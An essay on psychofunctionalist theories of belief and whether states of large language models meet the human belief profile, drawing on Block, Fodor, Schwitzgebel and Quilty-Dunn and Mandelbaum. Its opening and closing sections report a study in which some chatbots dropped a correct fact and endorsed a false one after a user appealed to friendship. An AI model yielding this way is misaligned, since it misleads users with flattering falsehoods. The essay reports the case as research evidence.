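# Psychofunctional accounts of belief and whether large language models fit them

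## Belief, functional roles and how a chatbot works

Psychofunctionalism, a theory of what mental states are, holds that a belief is whatever state follows the causal laws that psychologists find for human belief. Philosophers now ask whether any state of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follows those laws.

A woman named Ana and a chatbot may both answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain. If someone then told Ana that the capital is Barcelona, she would probably laugh, or ask where they got the idea, and go on thinking it is Madrid. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried this with chatbots in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*. The models first rejected the claim about Barcelona, but some, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed it later in the same conversation, after the user argued that the user and the chatbot were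 friends and that friends trust one another. The researchers didn't test people with the same script, so the prediction about Ana is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

At first, Ana and the chatbot gave the same correct answer. Whether both believed it depends first on what philosophers mean by "believe".

### Belief as an attitude

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has, roughly, whenever she takes something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe such things without reflecting on them or feeling any doubt about them. The English phrase "I believe that" is a poor guide to this usage because, as the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, speakers use it sometimes for a faith-like conviction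 and sometimes to signal that they are unsure.

Belief is what philosophers call a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "It is raining" and its Spanish translation express the same one. An attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A report of an attitude, such as "Ana believes that it is raining", therefore has a subject, an attitude and a proposition. Ana might instead hope, doubt or fear that it is raining, and the proposition would stay the same.

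Philosophers usually sort these attitudes into two groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls believing, suspecting and expecting cognitive, and desiring, wishing and hoping conative. The groups differ in "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so if Ana believes it is raining when the sky is clear, she is mistaken. If she only wishes it were raining, her wish is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

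Producing a sentence is different from believing what it says. An actor can say "It is raining" on a dry stage without believing it, and someone who notices rain may say nothing. The word "Madrid" on a screen therefore doesn't show what mental state, if any, accompanies it.

### What makes a state a belief

Functionalists define a mental state, such as a thought, a desire or a pain, by its role in the system it belongs to, whatever the system is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, compares mental terms with "carburettor". Anything that mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber is a carburettor, whatever metal it is made of.

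A belief's role has three parts: its causes, its interactions with other mental states, and its effects on behaviour. Ana's belief that it is raining, for example, is typically caused by evidence such as drops on the window or a wet colleague in the doorway. Together with her belief that the washing is on the line, it leads her to conclude that the washing is getting wet, and if she wants to stay dry, it leads her to intend to take an umbrella. She then takes the umbrella, and if someone asks about the weather and she has no reason to hide her opinion, she says that it is raining.

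The middle part separates functionalism from behaviourism, the older attempt to define mental states purely by stimulus and response. No single piece of behaviour goes with believing that it is raining. A man who enjoys singing in the rain may believe it just as firmly as Ana and leave his umbrella at home. His behaviour depends on his desires as well as the belief, so a definition that leaves out other mental states will fit some believers and miss others. Block also recalls Hilary Putnam's argument about perfect actors, which is that one can imagine people who are in pain yet have all the behavioural tendencies of people who are not.

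Defining each mental state by way of the others looks circular. Functionalists escape the circle with a device called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Start with a theory of the states in question. Here is an absurdly small one: drops on the window cause the belief that it is raining, memories of past soakings cause the desire to stay dry, and the belief and the desire together cause umbrella-taking. Now replace the names of the two mental states with variables and claim only that something fills each place:

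∃x₁∃x₂ (drops on the window cause x₁, and memories of past soakings cause x₂, and x₁ and x₂ together cause umbrella-taking)

If T(x₁, x₂) stands for the part in brackets, then relative to this theory, a person y believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) and y has x₁]. The definition introduces both states at once without naming either. A full version would treat "memories" in the same way, since remembering is also a mental state.

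The formula doesn't mention neurons, so a state of a silicon chip would satisfy it if it stood in the right causal relations. Philosophers call this feature multiple realizability, and it is why functionalism allows that machines might have mental states. Block thinks it is also the theory's weakest point. He argues that it seems conceivable for something to have exactly the causes and effects of pain and still not be a pain. It is less clear whether this worry has as much force for belief, which need not feel like anything in particular.

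Analytic functionalists take the theory that goes into the formula from common sense, while psychofunctionalists take it from the experimental study of human cognition. This choice can affect whether a machine counts as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many accounts of belief apply to "language agents", programs that build on a language model and keep their records in plain English. It concedes that a psychofunctionalist may deny that these programs have beliefs, because their internal workings differ so much from those of a human being.

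### Beliefs in store and degrees of belief

Suppose Ana takes a phone call and stops thinking about the rain for ten minutes. She still believes that it is raining. Philosophers call the belief occurrent while she is thinking about it and standing (or dispositional) the rest of the time. For those who think of beliefs as representations in the mind, a standing belief is stored in memory and becomes occurrent when she retrieves it to think or plan with. Ana's belief about Madrid is almost always standing, since she may go months without thinking of Spain. She also has tacit beliefs, which are things she has never considered but would agree to at once, such as that the pavement outside is wetter than her carpet. On the representational view, these are conclusions she could easily draw from what she has already stored.

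So far this report has treated belief as all or nothing. Ana believes that it is raining, believes that it is not, or has no settled view. But people are also more confident of some things than of others, and many formal models represent this confidence by giving each proposition a credence, or degree of belief, between 0 (certainty that it is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to measure a credence is with a bet. If Ana thinks rain tomorrow is three times as likely as no rain, she should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise, and her credence in rain is 0.75.

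Full belief may be a different attitude from high credence, though the question is unsettled. Someone who holds one of ten thousand lottery tickets has a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose, yet some philosophers find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose and regards the matter as open. The same woman may fully believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is much lower.

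### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Every connection in the web has a number attached, its weight, and training consists of adjusting these numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process in stages. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for each possible next one:

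P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The capital of Spain is", a well-trained model gives "Madrid" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses this prediction task on text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words in total. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not much use in conversation. It may follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

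Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of material. They begin with examples of prompts and good responses, then use human rankings of answers to favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Fine-tuning produces the familiar assistant character, a courteous speaker who says "I", answers questions and corrects errors. The character is a trained pattern in the output, and philosophers disagree about whether a belief, if there is one, would belong to the character, the weights or a single conversation.

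Some critics conclude from this that a chatbot only predicts tokens and so cannot have anything like a belief. Millière and Buckner call this inference a redescription fallacy. The critics overlook fine-tuning, which optimises the model for more than prediction, and they confuse the task a system was trained on with a full account of what it does. On Millière and Buckner's argument, being trained to predict tokens does not by itself rule out belief, so the question depends on evidence about trained models.

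During a conversation, the model's weights stay fixed, but the text in its context window changes. The context window is the text the model can use to produce its next output. It normally includes the user's messages, the model's own replies and any instructions from the company that runs the service. A mechanism called attention lets each token's processing draw on the others in the window, so a remark made ten messages ago can affect the current answer.

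Many recent models also write out reasoning text before they reply, and this text goes into the context window with everything else. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much this text affects a model's answers. They gave two models, one from the Gemma family and one from DeepSeek, cases such as judging how likely it was that a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five separate stretches of reasoning and, from the end of each, asked several times for a probability. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a single case was due to which stretch of reasoning the model had written. The reasoning can influence an answer without being a sound argument for it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logic of such text can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

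Finally, some chatbots have a saved memory. Commonly, the software around the model stores notes from earlier conversations and puts some of them into the context window of a new one. This looks like remembering to the user, but the model's weights don't change, and deleting the notes removes their influence.

### Two kinds of change

A chatbot can therefore change in two ways. Training alters the weights, which affects every later conversation with that version of the model. A conversation alters only the text in the context window. If a user talks a chatbot into agreeing that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and then opens a new conversation with no saved notes, the chatbot starts from the old weights and will most likely answer "Madrid" again. By contrast, what people tell Ana goes into the same memory she keeps after the conversation ends, so if someone persuaded her about Barcelona,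 she would still be persuaded the next morning.

A test of a model at a single moment will miss all of this. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment is a careful test of this kind. For each of 500 cases in three fields (screening for kidney disease, Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments), they asked a model 16 different questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision. They inferred one number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, treated it as the model's credence, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability provided over 90 per cent of that predictive power.

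That is good evidence that the answers are coherent. It is weaker evidence of belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, because a sceptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything. Millière and Buckner also report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the usual ways of reading credences off a model are unreliable, partly because the answers vary randomly between runs. Smolin and Wilder's method partly addresses this, since it treats each answer as a noisy reading of the underlying number. But it was never meant to show whether that number forms or changes as a human belief does, and they warn against assuming that it does.

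These questions concern the dynamics of belief, meaning how a belief arises, what strengthens or weakens it, and how it changes in response to contrary evidence. What the belief makes a system say at one moment is a separate matter. Within the three-part role, dynamics covers the causes of a belief and much of its interaction with other states. Some philosophers leave causes out of the definition, so they count a state that produces the right words and actions as a belief however it arose. But a psychofunctionalist wants to know how Ana and the chatbot each came to answer "Madrid", and what happened in each of them when they were told "Barcelona".

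## The psychofunctional theory of belief

Psychofunctionalism grew out of a point about how scientists classify things. Physicists classify particles by their electric charge and not by their distance from the North Pole because, as Block and Fodor (1972) explained in *What Psychological States are Not*, some fundamental laws of physics depend on a particle's charge and none depends on that distance. They thought mental states should be classified in the same way, so that two states belong to the same type if the same psychological laws govern them. On this view, finding out what belief is requires finding out which laws govern it.

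### From machine tables to laws

Block and Fodor thought that earlier philosophers had looked at too few laws. Behaviourists considered only the laws that connect mental states with behaviour and left out those by which one mental state affects another. Physicalists, who identify each type of mental state with a type of physical state, relied on the laws of neurology, although two quite different brain states might play the same psychological role.

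Most of Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* concerns a version of functionalism that Hilary Putnam modelled on the computer. This version identifies each mental state with a state in a machine table, which lists, for each state and input, what a machine will do and which state it will enter next. Block illustrates such a table with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If a customer puts in five cents, the machine gives out nothing and moves from its first state to its second. Another five cents produces a Coke and returns the machine to its first state. On a crude reading of the theory, the first state would be a desire for ten cents, though Block adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything.

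Beliefs don't fit into a table like this. A table is a finite list, but a person can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on without end, ignoring the limits of memory and lifespan. Believing that it is raining is also somehow part of believing that it is raining and cold, and a list of separate states can't show that one of them is part of another. The table also draws some distinctions too finely. If one man is most likely to say "damn" when he stubs his toe and another is most likely to say "darn", they have different types of pain according to the table. Block and Fodor concluded that beliefs are more like sentences, which people build from a stock of words by applying the same rules repeatedly.

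### Common sense or science

Block introduced the name "psychofunctionalism" in *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978, and used Ramsey sentences to set the theory beside its rival. In both definitions, T is a theory that links mental states to one another, to inputs (I) such as light entering the eye, and to outputs (O) such as a movement of the hand, and F₁ is the variable that replaces "the belief that it is raining":

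Analytic functionalism: y believes that it is raining ↔ ∃F₁…∃Fₙ [T-common-sense(F₁…Fₙ; I₁…Iₖ; O₁…Oₘ) and y has F₁]

Psychofunctionalism: y believes that it is raining ↔ ∃F₁…∃Fₙ [T-science(F₁…Fₙ; I₁…Iₖ; O₁…Oₘ) and y has F₁]

They are the same apart from the theory inside the brackets, but that can matter a good deal. A tiny common-sense theory, like the one about rain and umbrellas, mentions only familiar causes and effects. One in the style of experimental psychology could look quite different. Here x₂ replaces "discomfort":

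∃x₁∃x₂ (hearing "It is raining" causes x₁, and x₁ together with the sight of a dry street causes x₂, and x₂ causes whichever change of mind removes x₂ most easily, and y has x₁)

Anyone could write the common-sense version from everyday experience, such as being out in the rain, but writing the psychofunctional version requires doing experiments or reading about them. Many people would also deny that the psychofunctional version is true of them.

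The common-sense definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) wanted the theory to contain only platitudes that are common knowledge, so that "everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them". Block objected that platitudes are often wrong. Lewis's answer was to require only that most of them hold, but Block thought this would make it even harder to distinguish some sensations. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin at once, yet hardly anyone knows its typical causes or effects, so there are no platitudes about it. A definition made of platitudes can't distinguish two sensations like this, and a looser definition will fail to distinguish even more pairs.

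The choice of theory also affects what counts as an input or an output. Block imagines surgeons who remove a woman's brain for cleaning and keep it connected to her body by radio. An accident then destroys the body. She can presumably still think, but she no longer does any of the things that common sense expects of a thinker. A psychofunctionalist can still treat her as a believer by counting signals in the nerves as the inputs and outputs, whereas an analytic functionalist can count only what ordinary observers can see.

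Block preferred psychofunctionalism to Lewis's theory but was not convinced by the usual arguments for it. According to one of them, psychologists have the job of discovering what mental states are, and they discover causal roles. Block replied that the same reasoning fails in physics. Protons and antiprotons have mirror-image roles in physical theory, so defining them by role alone would wrongly make them the same particle. A psychofunctionalist can answer that minds are a special case, but then the argument no longer follows from how science works in general. Block's best-known complaint, that the theory unfairly excludes minds built differently from human ones, applies to belief too. But he thought causal roles capture beliefs better than they capture pains. It is hard to imagine two people whose minds work in exactly the same way when one believes p and disbelieves q and the other believes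 q and disbelieves p.

### The missing laws

A definition of this kind is only as informative as the theory it is based on, and for a long time psychofunctionalists had almost no theory of belief to use. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, recall that the only law anyone seemed to offer was the practical syllogism, which says that if someone wants a result and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will perform the action. Common sense already includes this principle, so a scientific definition of belief based on it alone would have been hard to distinguish from Lewis's.

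According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, philosophers like Block and Fodor were, by historical accident, close to cognitive psychology and mostly overlooked the work social psychologists had been doing since the 1950s on how people change their minds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that social psychologists tend to write about "attitudes" or "cognitions" where a philosopher would write "beliefs", and this difference in vocabulary may have helped to hide the connection.

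Four decades after Block and Fodor's paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel still complained, in *A dispositional approach to attitudes* (2013), that nobody had presented a psychofunctional theory "except as an optimistic promise or simplistic cartoon sketch of the mind". In their paper, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue against Schwitzgebel's own account of belief and try to supply the missing theory.

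### Two pillars

Their theory rests on two claims, which they call its pillars. One is that believing something means having a certain relation to a structured mental representation. A mental representation is something in the mind that stands for something else, and it is structured if it has parts, as a sentence has words. For example, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers, which is why both are about the same animals.

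Different attitudes can also involve the same representation. Ana can believe that it is raining today and, during a drought, hope that it is raining, using the same mental sentence both times. Philosophers sometimes picture this as a "belief box" and a "hope box" into which the mind can put copies of one sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike this picture because it suggests that people keep all their beliefs in one place. They think the mind literally stores beliefs, as a computer stores data, but in separate groups that may be inconsistent with one another.

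The other pillar concerns the relation. If belief and hope can share a representation, something else must make one of them a belief. On this theory, it is the set of laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs. The two pillars together give this definition:

y believes that p ↔ y stands in R to a mental representation with the content p, where R is the relation that follows the laws of belief

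The representation determines what Ana believes. The laws determine that she believes it, and doesn't merely hope or imagine it.

### The laws in the belief profile

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum close with a list of generalisations, which together form what this literature needs and had lacked, a belief profile. Here is each of them, applied to Ana's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain:

1. People acquire beliefs automatically and ballistically. Once Ana understands the claim that Madrid is the capital, she believes it without deciding to, and she can't stop the process midway.
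2. Evidence against a belief causes discomfort. If someone tells Ana that the capital is Barcelona, she has an unpleasant feeling that she is motivated to escape.
3. People change their beliefs in ways that relieve the discomfort. Ana will tend to take whatever way out is easy, such as deciding that the speaker is a fool, whether or not it is the most rational.
4. A belief grows stronger over time if left alone. Ana will be surer about Madrid next year, even if she never thinks about Spain.
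5. Repetition makes a belief stronger still. Each time Ana thinks that Madrid is the capital, she becomes a little more convinced.
6. Use makes a belief more accessible. The more often Ana calls the belief to mind, the more readily it comes.

The discomfort in laws 2 and 3 is cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. Laws 5 and 6 are easy to confuse because both involve repetition. Strength is how firmly a person holds a belief, while accessibility is how easily they can retrieve it. A man may be certain of his first teacher's name and still need a minute to recall it.

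The list is open-ended. In a footnote, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest adding anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting number pulls a later estimate toward it. Elsewhere they say that people avoid information that reflects badly on what they believe, and that an extremely strong belief can grow stronger in response to contrary evidence. Their closing list omits inferential promiscuity, the capacity of any belief to combine with any other relevant one in reasoning, although they write that there is arguably no better candidate for a defining feature of belief.

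They don't say how many of the laws a state must follow to count as a belief, or what happens to the definition if one of the laws turns out to be false. They could borrow Lewis's solution and require a state to follow most of the laws. But then they would have to say which laws a believer can do without, and in an unusual case that choice could decide whether a state counts as a belief.

### Schwitzgebel's alternative

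One could accept all six laws and still doubt, as Schwitzgebel does, that a belief is a stored representation. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) defends a form of dispositionalism, on which to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the pattern of dispositions typical of someone who believes it. A disposition is a tendency, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck. If Ana believes that it is raining, she tends to take an umbrella when she wants to stay dry, to conclude that the washing is getting wet, and to feel surprised if she opens the door to sunshine. Schwitzgebel counts all three tendencies as part of the pattern, whereas the older behaviourists would have counted only the first. He leaves open what inside Ana produces the pattern.

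Dispositionalists think belief is like a personality trait. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person can be extraverted without having any single mental state that makes her so, and dispositionalists think the same is true of a person who believes that it is raining.

Much of Schwitzgebel's case rests on examples of people who seem to be between believing and not believing. In one example, a mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is likely to tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she tends to act and feel, there is nothing left to discover about whether she believes he smokes. But a representation is presumably either in her mind or not, so a representationalist seems to have to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

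Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that she believes both things and stores them separately. They point out that, in Schwitzgebel's description, the mother openly deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's child smokes marijuana. They explain that the topic activates both of her beliefs, the conflict causes discomfort, and she relieves it by being harsh about somebody else. The example neatly illustrates how the laws could explain behaviour that Schwitzgebel only describes, but it is weak evidence because the mother is fictional and a real one might simply disapprove of marijuana.

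Their treatment of forgetting is more convincing. Suppose that over many years a man gradually loses the ability to recall or recognise the name of an old acquaintance, Guthrie. There may be no moment at which he stops believing that the name is Guthrie, which seems to conflict with the idea that a belief is either stored or not. But storing something is different from being able to access it. He might fail to produce the name when asked and still pick it out of a list. Access can therefore fade gradually while the representation remains stored, and psychologists can test for this.

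### Causes

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositionalists can't explain how beliefs make anything happen. The argument runs as follows:

1. Beliefs cause actions, and in reasoning they cause other beliefs.
2. A disposition causes nothing by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a tendency to take an umbrella leads to action only when a mental event sets it off.
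3. If the dispositionalist says that the real cause is whatever underlies the tendency, as a molecular structure underlies the glass's fragility, then this basis is either neural or psychological.
4. It isn't neural, because no type of brain state corresponds to each belief.
5. If it is psychological, the available candidates are mental representations, and the dispositionalist has adopted the rival theory.

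A dispositionalist could avoid this objection by denying that beliefs cause anything. But Schwitzgebel accepts that people use their beliefs as premises in reasoning, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider reasoning a causal process.

The second premise supports neither side over the other, since a stored representation also does nothing until something activates it. The fourth premise supports less than it seems to. Glass and dry spaghetti are fragile for different reasons, and every breakage still has a cause. Ana's belief might likewise depend on one arrangement of neurons and her neighbour's on another, and we could still fully explain what each of them did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if the neural basis varied this much, it would be hard to see how beliefs could produce behaviour so predictably. But functionalists of every kind face a version of that question, because they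 all allow different physical states to play the same role.

That leaves the fifth premise. Representations may well play a large part in how rain leads someone to take an umbrella, but it doesn't follow that one of them has exactly the content "It is raining". Schwitzgebel can accept all the representations that psychologists find and deny only that believing consists in having a particular one. He has admitted that he doesn't quite know what to say about causation. In 2002 he was willing to identify a belief with its underlying basis, provided that a law of nature ensures that the basis and the pattern of dispositions always occur together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that no neural basis will meet that condition.

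Their answer to the comparison with personality is better. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, but his conscientiousness isn't a component of his mind that interacts with what he sees and moves his hands. They want a theory of belief to identify such components. The argument shows that dispositionalists leave much for others to explain, though it doesn't refute dispositionalism.

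### Spades, clubs and double negatives

The card-sorting argument starts from a finding that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though both groups should end up with the same cards. So the difference must come from how each group thinks of the task, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that how people think of a task is a matter of what they believe it to be.

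A representationalist can explain the delay by an extra step in reasoning. When a spade turns up, a person who believes that she should collect spades and clubs recognises the card as a spade, finds "spade" in her instruction, and puts it on the pile. A person with the other instruction probably also recognises it as a spade, but she then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart before she can match it to what she believes. This takes time and gives her another chance to make a mistake. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if a belief were only a tendency to sort certain cards, the two people should have the same tendency, because their instructions pick out the same cards.

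A dispositionalist can reply that the two groups differ in more than how they sort the cards, since they would also describe their task differently if asked. The dispositionalist could also add slowness to the pattern for the negative belief, but that would only record the experimental result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rightly ask where the slowness comes from, and the structure of the instruction is a good answer. But that answer concerns a belief that someone is using at that moment, with the experimenter's words fresh in her mind. It is harder to establish whether Ana's belief about Madrid has a sentence-like structure during the months when she never thinks about Spain, and card-sorting experiments won't settle that.

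### Two names for one man

Ana might believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens wrote it, even though Twain and Clemens were the same man. Philosophers call this feature of belief "opacity". Any theory of belief should explain how it is possible.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, Ana can have two mental representations of the same man without knowing that they stand for one person. Her belief about the book involves the "Twain" representation, so she says yes when asked about Twain but hesitates when asked about Clemens. A dispositionalist can describe the same behaviour, but on this view the description leaves out why her tendencies differ, which is that she has two representations.

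Schwitzgebel treats such people as another case of in-between belief, in which someone sort of does and sort of doesn't believe something. That seems wrong for Ana. She has no doubts about Twain, and if she has never heard of Clemens, she has no wavering opinion about him either. The in-between description fits the worried mother much better than it fits Ana, who knows only a pen name. Of the three arguments, this one succeeds best as an explanation, but it supports only part of the theory. It gives a reason to think that Ana has separate ways of representing one man, but no particular reason to think that those representations are arranged like words in a sentence.

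### Tendencies that grow

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw another argument from the belief profile itself. According to law 4, a belief can strengthen while its owner ignores it, and they find it unclear how a disposition could do this if nobody ever exercised it. But ordinary dispositions can strengthen without being exercised. Glue, for example, becomes harder to pull apart as it dries, even though no one is pulling. A complete explanation has to include the underlying changes in the glue's chemistry, but it is not mysterious that the disposition strengthens.

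A dispositionalist could even adopt the whole profile. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel allows that the typical pattern of dispositions may come from folk psychology or from science. A dispositionalist who took the scientific option could include tendencies to accept a claim on understanding it, to feel bad when evidence counts against it, and to grow surer of it with repetition. They would then accept the laws of belief but deny that a belief is a stored representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that this lists the laws without explaining why they hold. That is a serious objection, but in making it they would concede that the laws themselves don't refute dispositionalism.

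### How much architecture?

Schwitzgebel's main objection to representationalism is that it commits philosophers to far too specific a picture of cognitive architecture, meaning the basic organisation of the mind, such as what it stores and in what form. Schwitzgebel (2023) divides this objection into three problems in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*

The "Problem of Causal Specification" is the problem of identifying which representation causes an action on a given occasion. When Ana picks up her umbrella, she might be using "It is raining", "It is raining here", or "The street is wet and I have no hood". If beliefs are stored sentences, one or more of these should be the cause, and nobody knows how to find out which. There may be a fact about this that psychologists haven't yet discovered, but it is fair to ask why the definition of belief should depend on there being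 one.

The "Problem of Tacit Belief" is about how many representations a person has. Somebody who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine and fewer than 127, but it would be odd if she had stored a sentence for each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already treated an earlier version of this problem as an experimental question. If she has stored only the claim that there are eight, she should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They add that reaction times alone can't decide the matter. Recalling an old password may take longer than judging whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush, even for someone who has never considered the question about atoms. Their proposal would help to separate the obvious cases, but it would help less with nearly redundant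 ones, such as "There are eight planets" and "The planets number eight", where the times would probably be similar.

The "Problem of Indiscrete Belief" concerns gradual change and in-between cases, such as the forgotten name and the worried mother. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storage and access deals with at least some of these. They admit that any representationalism that respects the evidence "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. If Ana can store a belief that she sincerely denies, neither her word nor her friends' judgment is a safe guide to what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are content to leave such cases to science. Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers should define belief by what people care about when they say that someone believes something, which is mostly how that person will act, think and feel.

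The dispute is still open. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, sides with representationalism, arguing that having a belief depends on what is going on inside a person. Schwitzgebel has said that he would give up dispositionalism if cognitive scientists found the particular structure that a person has when she believes, for example, that her daughter is at school. Nobody has found such a structure, but psychologists can still test the six laws, which are claims about how people change their minds, without first settling what a belief is made of.

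## How the theory could be tested on a chatbot

Someone who accepts the psychofunctional definition of belief, and doubts that chatbots work much like people, can argue like this:

1. A state is a belief only if it has the human belief profile, or enough of it.
2. No state of any chatbot has enough of that profile.
3. Therefore, no chatbot believes anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks chatbots have beliefs has to reject one of the premises. Premise 1 is a philosophical claim, and Block's complaint about excluding unfamiliar minds applies to it. Premise 2 is a claim about chatbots that experiments could show to be false.

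In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini come close to accepting premise 2 when they allow that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs. But they point only to a difference in internal workings, which functionalism permits. A psychofunctionalist needs to name a psychological law that the program's states break.

In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed, and the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in that file. A sentence doesn't become more firmly held by staying in the file, which seems to break the law that beliefs strengthen when left alone. But the software also uses a language model to rate how important each memory is and which ones are relevant now, so some sentences are retrieved more readily than others. Someone would have to examine the software to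 find out whether that depends on how often the agent has used them, as the law about accessibility requires.

One state of one chatbot would be enough to refute premise 2. Supporting it takes much more evidence, since a model that breaks one law may follow the other five. A fair test would check whether the same model follows several laws, ideally in its attitude to the same claim. If a model accepts claims about chemistry automatically and defends claims about politics stubbornly, it may have no single state that follows both laws.

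### What would be doing the believing?

A chatbot's belief, if it has one, might belong to the weights, to a single conversation, or to the assistant character. This question doesn't arise for Ana's belief about Madrid, because she has the same brain and memory in every conversation. The laws in the belief profile describe changes, so whatever has the belief must last long enough to undergo them.

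Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that the weights, which last longest, store a model's standing representations, and that its occurrent ones are activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while it processes a text. This fits the Madrid case well. The weights keep the model disposed to answer "Madrid" even when nobody is asking, and when somebody asks, the activations briefly carry that information.

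When Ana recalls that Madrid is the capital, though, her stored belief is supposed to become a little stronger and easier to retrieve. A chatbot's activations don't change its weights. So if the weights are the believer, nothing that happens in a conversation can strengthen or revise a belief, and an experimenter would have to look for the human laws of belief during training.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation. On his view, we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based threads of memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out how Chalmers gets there by elimination:

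- The model itself is a set of numbers, which compute nothing until some hardware runs them.
- A particular piece of hardware handles many people's conversations at once, and one conversation can move between machines without the user noticing.
- A running copy of one model, spread over several machines, is a better candidate, but a company can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
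- That leaves the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before.

Chalmers compares the passing on of the conversation to memory. According to the essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he also compares such an entity to an online shopping basket. The shopper has one basket throughout, even though computers around the world may take turns running it.

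The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a conversation whose first step runs in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Birch allows that a model might have a momentary mental state during a single pass through the network. A psychofunctionalist could hardly test such a state, because it would end before anyone could repeat the claim, contradict it or let some time pass without mentioning it.

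Against Birch, Keeling and Street argue that the believer is the character, which exists in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines take part. Their argument relies on a form of interpretationism, on which the character has beliefs if treating it as having them lets us predict a conversation far more efficiently than describing the computation would. They don't extend this to every character. When two people play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, the players' minds explain the game more simply, so on their view the queen has no mind of her own.

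A psychofunctionalist can accept the character as a candidate without accepting this argument, since a character can be easy to predict without following the laws of human psychology. But in practice, it may be hard to tell whether a character has changed its beliefs or a different character has replaced it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that can generate many characters, and Congdon points out that the model's apparent beliefs reverse at once when a user asks for a villain. That looks more like a change of character than a change of mind. The same doubt applies to the chatbots that switched from Madrid to Barcelona in the name of friendship, since the assistant may have come to accept Barcelona or a more pliable character may have taken its place.

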